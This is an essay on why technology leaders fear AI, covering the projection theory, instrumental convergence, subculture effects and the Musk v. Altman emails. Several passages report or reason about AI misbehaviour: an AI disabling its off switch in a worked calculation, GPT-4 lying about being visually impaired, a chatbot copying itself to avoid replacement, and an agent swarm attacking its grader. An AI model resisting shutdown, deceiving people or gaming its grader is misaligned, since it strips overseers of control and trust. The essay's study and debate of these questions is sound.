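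Alexander also had professional reasons to be wary of the diagnosis. He described therapists who hear a woman say she thinks her husband hates their children and decide that she secretly hates them herself. They are then astonished to learn that the husband is abusing the children. Chiang was diagnosing Silicon Valley as a whole, while Alexander hesitates to call anything projection even in a single patient he doesn't know very well.

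Alexander's most damaging objection was that the theory began outside Silicon Valley. It came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who Alexander thought was living in Chicago at the time. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had given warnings decades earlier, and none of them had a company. Musk can hardly have modelled the feared AI on himself if he got the idea from a philosopher. The idea may still have appealed to him because it looked familiar, and Alexander didn't explain why it spread so well from Oxford to technology founders.

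Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misread the essay. One commented that Chiang was writing about capitalism and calling it dangerous for the reasons billionaires give for fearing AI. This is partly fair, since Chiang ended by calling for companies to behave better. But Chiang also denied that the fears reflect a real threat, arguing mainly that superintelligence might take any form. Alexander did not answer that claim in his post.

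### Why almost any goal might lead to the same behaviour

An answer to this argument had existed for years. It is called instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue many of the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Omohundro's example was a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers take special care, it will have reason to resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. More computers and spare copies of itself would also help it win.

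Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove a theorem. It has a 90% chance of succeeding if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first, so its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling the switch would take some effort and reduce its chance of finding a proof to 88%, but nobody could then stop it. Since 88% is better than 72%, an AI that always chooses the plan most likely to succeed will disable the switch.

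The calculation would be the same if the goal were strawberries. It doesn't assume a wish to live or a love of power, and it also applies to Chiang's harmless mathematician. As one of Alexander's commenters put it, someone who cared only about proving theorems, and had the power, would turn other people's atoms into more brain to prove them with.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from goals, so Pinker's distinction does not answer him. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could accompany almost any final goal, so he thinks nobody should count on an intelligent machine having goals that are good for people. Geoffrey Hinton reasons similarly. According to MIT Sloan, he accepts that AI has no inherent motivation to find food or stay alive, but he worries that someone will let AI systems create their own subgoals and that the systems will soon learn that control is useful.

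In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough not to test it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request. He argues that balancing conflicting goals is part of being intelligent. But Bostrom's machine may understand the request perfectly and have no goal that gives it a reason to care. Pinker is relying on intelligence to supply a motive, which contradicts his own distinction between the two.

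His point about testing is better, but it becomes less reassuring the faster AI develops. In 2015 he expected plenty of time for corrections because progress was "hype-defyingly slow". That view is hard to defend now that Anthropic reports that its own model writes most of the company's code.

Instrumental convergence also has a gap, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in Amanda Gefter's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026). Someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop him. In the arithmetic above, the AI disables the switch because the proof is its only goal. If it also had the goal of not defying its operators, and gave that more weight than 16 extra percentage points of success, it would leave the switch alone. So the danger depends both on the AI's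 intelligence and on whether engineers can reliably train that restraint into it, which is a large part of what AI safety researchers disagree about.

Gefter also interviewed the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks only something with a fragile body to maintain could care about surviving. Such a robot would put survival before any job, so survival couldn't be a mere subgoal, and the robot might refuse to go to Mars. This is a good argument against Hinton's more colourful remarks about chatbots that want to live. It is weaker against Omohundro's example of a robot that could disable its off switch without caring about anything in Di Paolo's sense.

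The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* makes a related objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares think it makes no difference whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win. The essay's author replies that whether a machine really wants things affects what we can expect it to do. A person who plays Stockfish will lose either way, but it is less clear that the same reasoning applies to the world beyond chess.

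The swarm of OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident did something like what Omohundro described when it targeted its own grader. This is some evidence that AI can adopt harmful means without human drives, but it can't have caused fears that the leaders had already been voicing for years. A good argument for a fear also doesn't show that a particular leader was persuaded by it. Musk might believe in instrumental convergence because he has followed the reasoning, or because it seems natural to him that a machine would do anything to reach its goal.

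### What psychologists have found about projection

Chiang and Pinker relied on the idea of defensive projection. According to a research grant summary in the database Grantome, clinicians have believed in this idea since the Freuds, but there is "very little compelling empirical evidence" for it.

In 1997, Leonard Newman, Kimberley Duff and Roy Baumeister proposed a testable mechanism in *A new look at defensive projection*. A man who fears that he is dishonest tries not to think about it, but the thought keeps returning. Similarly, people in a 1987 experiment who had tried not to think of a white bear thought of it more often afterwards. Because dishonesty is so often on his mind, he sees it in other people whenever their behaviour is ambiguous.

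Newman and his colleagues found that people who habitually avoid threatening thoughts about themselves denied having the traits they most disliked, but readily saw those traits in other people's ambiguous behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers falsely told volunteers that they had certain personality faults, then told them not to think about one of those faults. The volunteers then saw more of that fault in a stranger.

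Baumeister soon qualified the idea in a 1998 review with Karen Dale and Kristin Sommer. He accepted that people see their own unwanted traits in others, but suggested that this might be a by-product of trying not to think about those traits, with no protective value.

*Evidence that projection of a feared trait can serve a defensive function* (2003) reports two experiments that point the other way. In the first, researchers told some participants that they had a great deal of repressed anger and others that they had little, then let some in each group rate how angry an ambiguous person was. Among those who gave ratings, participants told they had a great deal of anger saw more of it in the other person. They also completed word fragments with fewer angry words than anyone else, as though attributing anger to someone else had made them think about it less. The second experiment found much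 the same with a different trait.

People also project onto some targets more than others. *Stereotypes focus defensive projection* describes four studies in which people whose self-image was threatened disparaged members of stereotyped groups on the same trait that was in question. Decades of films about murderous computers have given AI its own stereotype, so it might be an easy target too. That is a guess, because the participants were judging people, just after an experimenter had threatened their self-image.

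Chiang's theory has a deeper mismatch with defensive projection, which starts with a trait that a person cannot bear to recognise in himself, but the billionaires in Chiang's essay are rather proud of stopping at nothing. If they expect AI to do the same, the simpler explanation involves no hidden shame, only the ordinary mistake of assuming that others think as we do, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect.

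No published study appears to have tested these explanations on technology leaders, for example by measuring whether the more domineering or more powerful among them fear AI more, or whether those who readily attribute human qualities to machines do. Chiang, Pinker, Crawford and Rushkoff were interpreting what leaders wrote and how they behaved in public.

A proper test of projection would need ratings of each leader's ruthlessness from other people, such as former colleagues, preferably made before the leader said anything about AI. It would have to include leaders who are not alarmed, such as Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. It would also need to account for how well each leader knows the technical arguments, since ruthless people may read more about AI. If projection explains the fear, more ruthless leaders should worry more that AI will seize power, but should be no more worried than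 others about terrorists using AI to make a virus.

Small sample size is another obstacle. With ten chief executives, a correlation between ruthlessness and fear would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and correlations in personality research are seldom that large. With 400 employees, about 0.10 would be enough, but a study of employees would not test the theory about billionaires. Researchers could also borrow the 2003 design, telling some executives that a test had found them domineering and then asking all the participants to interpret an ambiguous account of an AI system, but probably few chief executives would agree to take part.

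### A shared picture of the future

The worldview explanation has better evidence than the psychological one because it concerns groups, which leave behind books, forums and conference programmes. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL. The movements are transhumanism, the hope of enhancing human beings through technology; Extropianism, an early version of transhumanism; singularitarianism, the expectation of runaway machine intelligence; cosmism, the hope of a future in space; the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky; effective altruism, the attempt to calculate how to do the most good; and longtermism, the view that the far future should be given great weight.

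Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and money, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the race to build human-level AI through their hopes of utopia. They place people who warn of AI catastrophe in the same tradition as people who promise utopia. The science writer Adam Becker takes a similar view. According to Lawfare's summary of his book, Yudkowsky, the novelist Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil created a loosely shared vision long before ChatGPT. They hoped that humanity would use AI to turn stars and galaxies into resources, or feared that people would become a resource themselves.

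Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* distinguishes descriptive beliefs about what will happen in the future from normative beliefs about what ought to happen, which helps explain how the two camps can be so close. Two people can agree that digital beings will inherit the Earth while one welcomes the prospect, as the essay says the Google founder Larry Page does, and the other dreads it.

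But if one worldview produces both attitudes, it can't explain why a given person has one and not the other. Amodei is alarmed, for example, but the investor Marc Andreessen isn't, though he also has cosmic hopes for technology. According to Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (2026), Andreessen believes that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. The worldview may still explain why people in these circles talk about extinction and immortality when outsiders talk about jobs.

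The leaders' beliefs about the future help to explain why they keep building a technology that alarms them. In *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026), Liz Bucar, a scholar of religion, argues that tech leaders' eschatologies, a theological term for beliefs about where the world is heading, are shaping how they develop AI. She reasons that what people believe is coming determines what they feel obliged to do now. Someone who is sure that superintelligence will arrive whatever he does will not see abstaining as a way to prevent it, and may feel bound to build it before somebody worse does. *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis* (2026), a column in La Nación, grants that this argument is reasonable but says it leaves out the leaders' messianic dreams, such as Musk's of settling Mars and Altman's of uploading his brain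 to the cloud.

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who helped write the company's June paper, once attributed much of the excitement about human-level AI to "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture", according to Christianity Today. He was talking about enthusiasm, though, not fear.

Comparisons with religion have the same weakness as Chiang's comparison with companies. A Social Science Research Council essay divides apocalyptic stories into stages, including a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials and a final crisis, and applies them to AI scenarios. Many accurate warnings about climate change would fit those stages too. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists earlier predictions that technology would end civilisation, from nuclear war to overpopulation, and notes that civilisation is still here. That is a reason to be cautious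 about such predictions in general, but nobody would be left to write the list if one had come true. The writer also accepts that the reasoning behind each prediction has to be judged separately.

### How a sincere belief can come from a subculture

People can wholeheartedly hold a belief that they got mostly from their friends. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, the Irish writer Mark O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months just over a decade ago in San Francisco, London and Oxford with a small group who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity unless people took very specific precautions. Many of them worked in the field. AI was still more or less an abstraction at the time, so they were persuaded by arguments, above all Bostrom's, and by one another, not by any existing system.

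The belief that AI is dangerous can persist at AI companies without anyone lying. People who find the arguments for it convincing apply to companies that discuss them, and people who find them silly work elsewhere. New employees hear the view from colleagues they admire and risk looking naive if they dismiss it. When an experiment gives an unclear result, everyone is ready to explain it the same way.

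Agreement within such a group is weaker evidence than it appears. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10%. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, said it was more than 10%, and O'Connell reports that Amodei agreed with Coxon. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each man's opinion alone would multiply the odds of danger by 1.5. Three independent opinions would multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4. If all three men took the estimate from the same books and conversations, the multiplier would stay near 1.5.

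The science writer Philip Ball argued in *Prospect* in October 2026 that the industry has long cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations the rest of us cannot understand, so successfully that its leaders now seem to believe it themselves. He connected the myth to stories that go back to *Frankenstein*, and to a habit among AI researchers of treating the human mind as a machine. Someone who thinks of people as faulty machines will naturally expect a better machine to be built. Ball makes a good case that the industry has had too much say in who counts as an expert, but his claim about what its leaders have come to believe is a guess, and he offers little evidence for it.

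Gefter's Quanta essay has more direct evidence that a familiar story can go further than the facts support. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and pretended to be visually impaired. The transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire someone and had given it an account, a false name and a credit card. The model did come up with the lie about its eyesight itself.

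Hinton told a London audience in 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced, and he took this as a sign that it didn't want to be shut down. Gefter found in the transcripts that researchers had ordered the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost", then shown it an email explaining the coming shutdown and how it might copy itself. The episode is therefore poor evidence of a will to live, but somewhat better evidence for instrumental convergence, because nobody had given the chatbot the goal of surviving, though the email had made copying itself an obvious option.

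In April, Gefter concluded that there is no reason to fear that an AI will scheme to avoid shutdown unless people tell it to. By September, Amodei was citing the OpenAI swarm, which had attacked without instructions. Even Mitchell, who considers much of the fear magical thinking, told Gefter that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm while merely playing a role.

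People who hold the alarmed view answer that the subculture gets its beliefs from evidence outsiders lack. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, said the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed and that competition keeps them building it. Those people do know more about the technology, but they are also more exposed to the subculture, and Marks's remark doesn't show whether their alarm comes from the knowledge or the exposure. Yann LeCun isn't alarmed, though he has been close to the technology for as long as anyone.

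Hinton is a better example for the defenders. He built his career on neural networks rather than in Bostrom's circle, and left Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers. When National Catholic Reporter looked into the religious language around AI, he gave a political reason for speaking out, which was to make the public put pressure on politicians. He readily saw a survival instinct in a stage-managed experiment, which suggests that a good story can sway him, but he became afraid without joining the subculture.

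## Private emails, diaries and court records

If AI leaders exaggerated the danger for the public, they should sound less worried in their private papers than in their speeches. The largest collection of such papers became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. Musk gave OpenAI at least $38 million and left its board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, claiming that they had betrayed a charity by turning it towards profit.

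A federal court in Oakland, California, tried the case in April and May 2026. On 18 May the jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and he said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether anybody had broken a promise. It also had no bearing on whether anybody feared AI, because the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had made clear that she did not want a debate about the technology's dangers.

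The exhibits are more informative. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes those made public by 30 April, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a web forum compilation, reproduces many of the founders' emails in full. The founders worried about what AI might do, who would control it, and what they themselves might lose.

### Danger from AI itself

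On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran, and promised to support all regulation. Altman did not specify what he feared, but his question about stopping AI suggests he saw some reason to stop it. Amodei still uses much the same argument to justify building a technology he fears.

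Over the following months Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". He proposed a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. He also planned bylaws requiring the directors' consent before the lab released technology that might endanger humanity. The lab had no product to sell at the time, which counts against the idea that its founders invented the danger as advertising. But it needed donors, and the main one, Musk, had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014.

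Musk offered to give OpenAI whatever time was useful, even at the expense of Tesla and SpaceX. He told Altman that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, then "action should follow belief". In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia to sell OpenAI an early supercomputer. He explained that the lab wanted to develop safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. He also said he hoped the lab was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions", a doubt he did not need to admit to get the computer.

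The founders' public and private statements did differ on openness. OpenAI had promised at its launch to spread AI as widely as possible. In January 2016 an acquaintance warned Musk that giving everything away might be very dangerous. Sutskever replied that doing so could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI if there were a "hard takeoff", a sudden improvement in AI too fast for anyone to respond to. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to its goal, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

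Here the founders were recruiting with a cheerful message while holding a more worried view in private, the reverse of what the commercial explanation predicts. But secrecy is also good for business, and the founders didn't hide their reservations completely. That March, Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker in which he conceded that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

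### Danger from whoever controls it

Musk told a jury that OpenAI, which he helped to found, existed because Larry Page of Google had insulted him, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. He testified that he met Page in 2015, that Page predicted an AI utopia, and that he worried Page wasn't taking the risks seriously. He said Page then called him a "specieist", meaning that he put people ahead of the digital beings that might come after them.

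This is only Musk's account. He gave it under oath, but he was recalling a conversation from eleven years earlier, and his version suited his lawsuit. The emails partly support it, since Altman also wanted to develop the technology before Google did. But they make the insult look less decisive, because it was Altman who suggested the project in May 2015, and Musk replied only that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

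If Musk's account is accurate, his fear of Page was also a fear of AI, because a man who would welcome digital successors might not try to stop them from replacing people. He was more often afraid of Demis Hassabis, whose company, DeepMind, belonged to Google. In November 2015 he suggested calling the new lab Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The following February, while telling Brockman to offer recruits more money, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" (also quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). By December 2018 he had left OpenAI's board and thought that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis".

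In 2017 Musk's partners began to fear the same thing about him. The group had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for computers, more than a charity could easily raise, and was negotiating over a company that could take investment. One draft gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. In August Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever insisted that nobody have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying". In September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as its board grew.

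In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI claimed that Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, insisted on full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past, and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. Altman repeated the claim about the children in court, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Both accounts come from Musk's opponents, but his own emails confirm that he wanted control at the start.

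### The "AGI dictatorship" email

On 20 September 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had signed. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create one. They told Musk it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had assured them he did not want to control the final AGI. But he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

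They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return" in two or three years drive their own decisions, and had kept quiet about control because they thought their shares were good enough. They compared this attitude with that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really expect to build AGI. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and he stopped funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

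I'd expect people inventing a fear to choose a safer moment.

The two men risked losing their largest donor by sending this email, and admitting that money had influenced them made them look bad. They also had something to gain, since the alternative was working for a company that Musk controlled. But the fear they expressed was mainly of a person. They treated AI as a tool powerful enough to make its owner a dictator, and did not discuss whether anyone could control it.

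Other documents from these years also mix several fears.

| Document | What AI might do | Who might control it | Money, staff or reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altman to Musk, June 2015** | Safety comes first | AI should empower individuals, but a governing group of five, including Altman and Musk, decides hard cases about its use | Researchers get a financial reward that does not depend on what they build |
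| **Brockman to Musk, January 2018** | "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" | OpenAI should not risk destroying the world in a close race | The "moral high ground" is OpenAI's biggest tool; staff leave over pay |
| **Zilis and Musk, February 2018** | A good future is very unlikely if nobody slows Hassabis down | Hassabis is ahead | Musk plans to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla |

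A critic could read Brockman's 2018 email as a marketing plan, because it lists safety work as one way to keep the moral high ground. He also wrote that this work should be more than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions, and someone who thought the danger was imaginary might have settled for a token effort. But he was writing to Musk, a donor who feared AI and had told him that day that OpenAI was heading for certain failure, so he had good reason to emphasise safety whatever he believed.

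### Brockman's diary and the fear of losing out

Brockman wrote his personal notes for himself. In September 2017 he wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". In November he wrote that it would be nice to be "making the billions". *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) called the notes the most damaging evidence supporting Musk's claim that his partners had lied to him.

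The notes leave little doubt that Brockman wanted to be rich. They don't show that he thought AI was safe, and he could have wanted a billion dollars and still feared what he was building. But if a leader had written only about danger in his emails and only about money in his diary, there would be good reason to trust the emails less. It is unclear how far this describes Brockman, because the parties to the lawsuit published only extracts from his diary.

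Roytburg quoted Brockman as writing "[He] cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", which sounds like a comment on somebody else. The longer passage that OpenAI published has no "he" and continues "don't wanna say that we're committed". Brockman was working out what he and Sutskever could honestly tell Musk. If they promised to remain a charity and became a for-profit company three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers treated this as evidence of concealment, while OpenAI presented it as the reason the two men never made the promise. Brockman also wrote in the same entry that taking the charity from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI accused Musk of quoting selectively, but its reply did not address the question about $1 billion.

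The same entry contains a test of Musk's sincerity like the one economists would suggest. After talking to Zilis, Brockman wrote that Musk was not going to risk his own money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman asked, "then why not?" The question is fair, though Musk had already given tens of millions. He also testified in 2026 that SpaceX was "life insurance for life as we know it", so he may have seen Mars as another precaution against catastrophe.

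In August 2018 Altman told Musk that he was inclined to take no shares in OpenAI, and might want some only if it ended up building something valuable other than AGI. That would make sense if he expected AGI to transform the economy, but he would also have wanted an estranged donor to believe that he didn't care about the money. At the trial, Musk's lawyers pointed out that OpenAI had dealings with several companies in which Altman held a stake.

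In June 2015, Altman and Musk were discussing a letter in favour of regulating AI, and Altman advised waiting until their lab was under way. He wrote that he could then release the letter with a message that he had been thinking about safety rules "now that we are doing this". This shows that at least one AI leader was planning from the beginning how a safety appeal would fit with the launch of his own organisation, though choosing a good moment for a warning doesn't make it false.

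### What executives say privately in 2026

There is no comparable set of documents from 2026, but executives have talked to reporters anonymously. In March, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported that several chief executives were privately nervous about an anti-AI backlash strong enough to drive a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 election. This is a fear of losing their own control to voters. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expressed it publicly in May, saying that bad politics could crush the AI companies if they did not share the wealth they create, according to Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026). Not everyone in the industry feels this fear, since executives at several frontier developers told Axios they were surprised to learn how unpopular AI was.

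Axios reported in July that when it asks AI leaders in private which risk worries them most, almost all name a deadly pathogen engineered with AI's help. A month earlier, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed an open letter about AI and biological weapons, so on this subject the leaders say much the same thing in private as in public. This fear is also hard to explain as projection, because it concerns terrorists rather than people like the leaders themselves.

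Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders thought it would happen within six to twelve months. The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and then move fast to shut AI down. OpenAI replied that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

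The report is some evidence that the executives believe in the danger, since they would have little reason to rehearse for an attack if they thought the danger was only a sales pitch. But they were also rehearsing for the public's anger. According to Curi, the planning consists mainly of educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster. A company could want this because it has thought hard about which laws would work, or because it wants to survive.

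Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, argues that for a decade fear inside the companies had "a human face", that of Hassabis, Musk or Altman, and that fear of the systems themselves has now been added to it. The emails do deal more with fear of people, but they show fear of the systems from early on. Sutskever was already worrying about unsafe AI in January 2016, and in notes of a call in September 2017 he suggested that OpenAI's mission might be to "minimize ex risk" (existential risk).

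Herbst also quotes Vishal Maini, a former Google DeepMind employee, who recalled that when he joined, nobody at any level was allowed to talk publicly about the possibility of human extinction. If he is right, the company was hiding alarm at that time rather than inventing it. However, he was speaking to Palisade Research, an advocacy group that shares his concern, and one former employee's memory of a rule is weaker evidence than a written copy would be.

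### Who chose the documents, and who was meant to read them

Reporters and lawyers selected nearly everything the public has seen. Musk needed evidence that his partners had deceived him about a charity, and OpenAI needed evidence that he had wanted to own it, so both sides looked for passages about shares, board seats and control. The exhibits contain far more about those subjects than about dangerous AI, which reflects the subject of the lawsuit at least as much as what the founders were thinking about.

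Musk's lawyers had a reason to look for signs that OpenAI's leaders never took safety seriously, yet no founder privately dismisses the danger in the exhibits that Field had described by 30 April. This is modest evidence that the founders were sincere. It would be stronger if the judge had allowed a fuller argument about AI's dangers, because both sides would have had more reason to search for private dismissals.

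The founders were also writing to persuade one another. Altman wanted Musk's money and name in 2015, and Brockman wanted his continued support in 2018. Musk wanted researchers to turn down higher salaries elsewhere, and when he edited OpenAI's launch announcement he told Altman that its whole point was "to attract top talent". Emails in which founders told Musk they feared AI were therefore partly appeals for his support, which makes them weaker evidence of private belief than a diary would be.

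Old emails are weak evidence of present beliefs. When Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, he was planning a charity with fewer than a dozen staff. He now runs a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. His fear may have faded as his stake grew, or it may have deepened as the models improved. Musk now competes against OpenAI in the race he was complaining about. In February 2023, Altman told him that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt, and Musk replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He launched xAI the same year.

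The trial opened only one company's files, and Amodei, who now warns about AI most insistently, was not one of the main correspondents in them. Future lawsuits may produce less candid documents because AI executives have now seen Brockman's diary in the newspapers.

### How private papers exposed a gap at Exxon

Private papers can sometimes establish that a company knew more than it admitted publicly. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes did this for the oil company ExxonMobil in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They collected the forecasts that the company's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and scientific journals, and compared them with the temperatures that followed.

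Depending on the measure, between 63% and 83% of the forecasts proved accurate. On average, the scientists predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, about the same as independent researchers did. On a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast, the company's projections averaged 72%, while those the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

In public, the company's leaders cast doubt on climate modelling. In 1999 Lee Raymond, then chief executive, dismissed climate projections as the product of unproven models or speculation. ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion that it misled anyone. The comparison shows what the company's scientists had found, and Raymond might have persuaded himself that they were wrong. But he could not fairly call the models guesswork when his own company's models had been working for twenty years.

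The Exxon case was unusually easy to judge because the company's internal forecasts contained numbers, later temperature measurements confirmed them, and its public statements contradicted them. The OpenAI emails contain no such forecasts, a founder's fear of extinction can't be checked against measurements, and what the founders wrote privately about the danger mostly agrees with what they said in public. Catching an AI company the way Exxon was caught would require the opposite kind of document, an internal estimate, prepared for a decision about insurance or the release of a model, that put the risk of catastrophe close to zero while the chief executive was telling the public it was 10 or 20%.

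## Comparing people with more and less to gain

The OpenAI emails came from a handful of founders who all had a lab to build. If the commercial explanation is right, people with a smaller stake, meaning less to gain or lose if others believe their warnings, should be less alarmed. We can check this against people who spoke before there was an AI industry, companies that make their money in different ways, and researchers who have no company.

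### Warnings from before there was a product

In 1951 Alan Turing told a British audience that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual activity, including the design of better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

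None of these men had AI to sell, so the fear can clearly arise without a commercial motive, but that doesn't explain why a chief executive repeats it sixty years later. Good's paper is the most relevant to today's leaders because he opens it by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Critics find it suspicious that AI companies both fear the technology and build it, but Good, who had no company, also feared the machine and wanted it built.

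Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that people should prepare for it. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and in 2011 he told an interviewer on the web forum LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. DeepMind had no product at the time, but it had investors. One early backer, Peter Thiel, had also given money to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, so he was unlikely to be put off by talk of danger. The thesis is better evidence of Legg's sincerity than the interview because he wrote it before he had a company to fund.

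Altman's early warnings are harder to interpret. In February 2015, three months before he suggested an AI lab to Musk, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while he was setting up OpenAI, he said publicly that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The journalist Garrison Lovely recalls both remarks in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, and bets that what the founders said a decade ago was close to what they thought. Altman's firm, Y Combinator, earned its money from start-ups, so he had a reason to promote great companies but little reason to say that AI would end the world. Still, he could have made the June joke whether or not he believed either half of it.

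Altman became more cheerful about AI as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." An essay he published in September 2024 named only one specific downside of AI, disruption to the labour market. The next month, Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how good the world could become with AI, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. Both men sounded less alarmed as they had more to sell, the opposite of what one would expect if their warnings were simply marketing.

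A subtler version of the commercial explanation is still possible. Altman needed Musk's money and idealistic researchers in 2015, but by 2024 he needed customers and relaxed legislators, so commercial motives could also explain why his message changed. Both men were also warning about AI again by 2026, when their stakes were larger than ever.

### AI developers and the largest technology firms

Lovely's main argument compares companies. When he wrote in December 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, each worth over a trillion dollars. Those nine had produced half the growth in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in the two years since ChatGPT appeared. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served these firms' interests, their leaders should be among the people spreading it. So he collected the leaders' public statements about extinction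 and reports of what a few had said in private.

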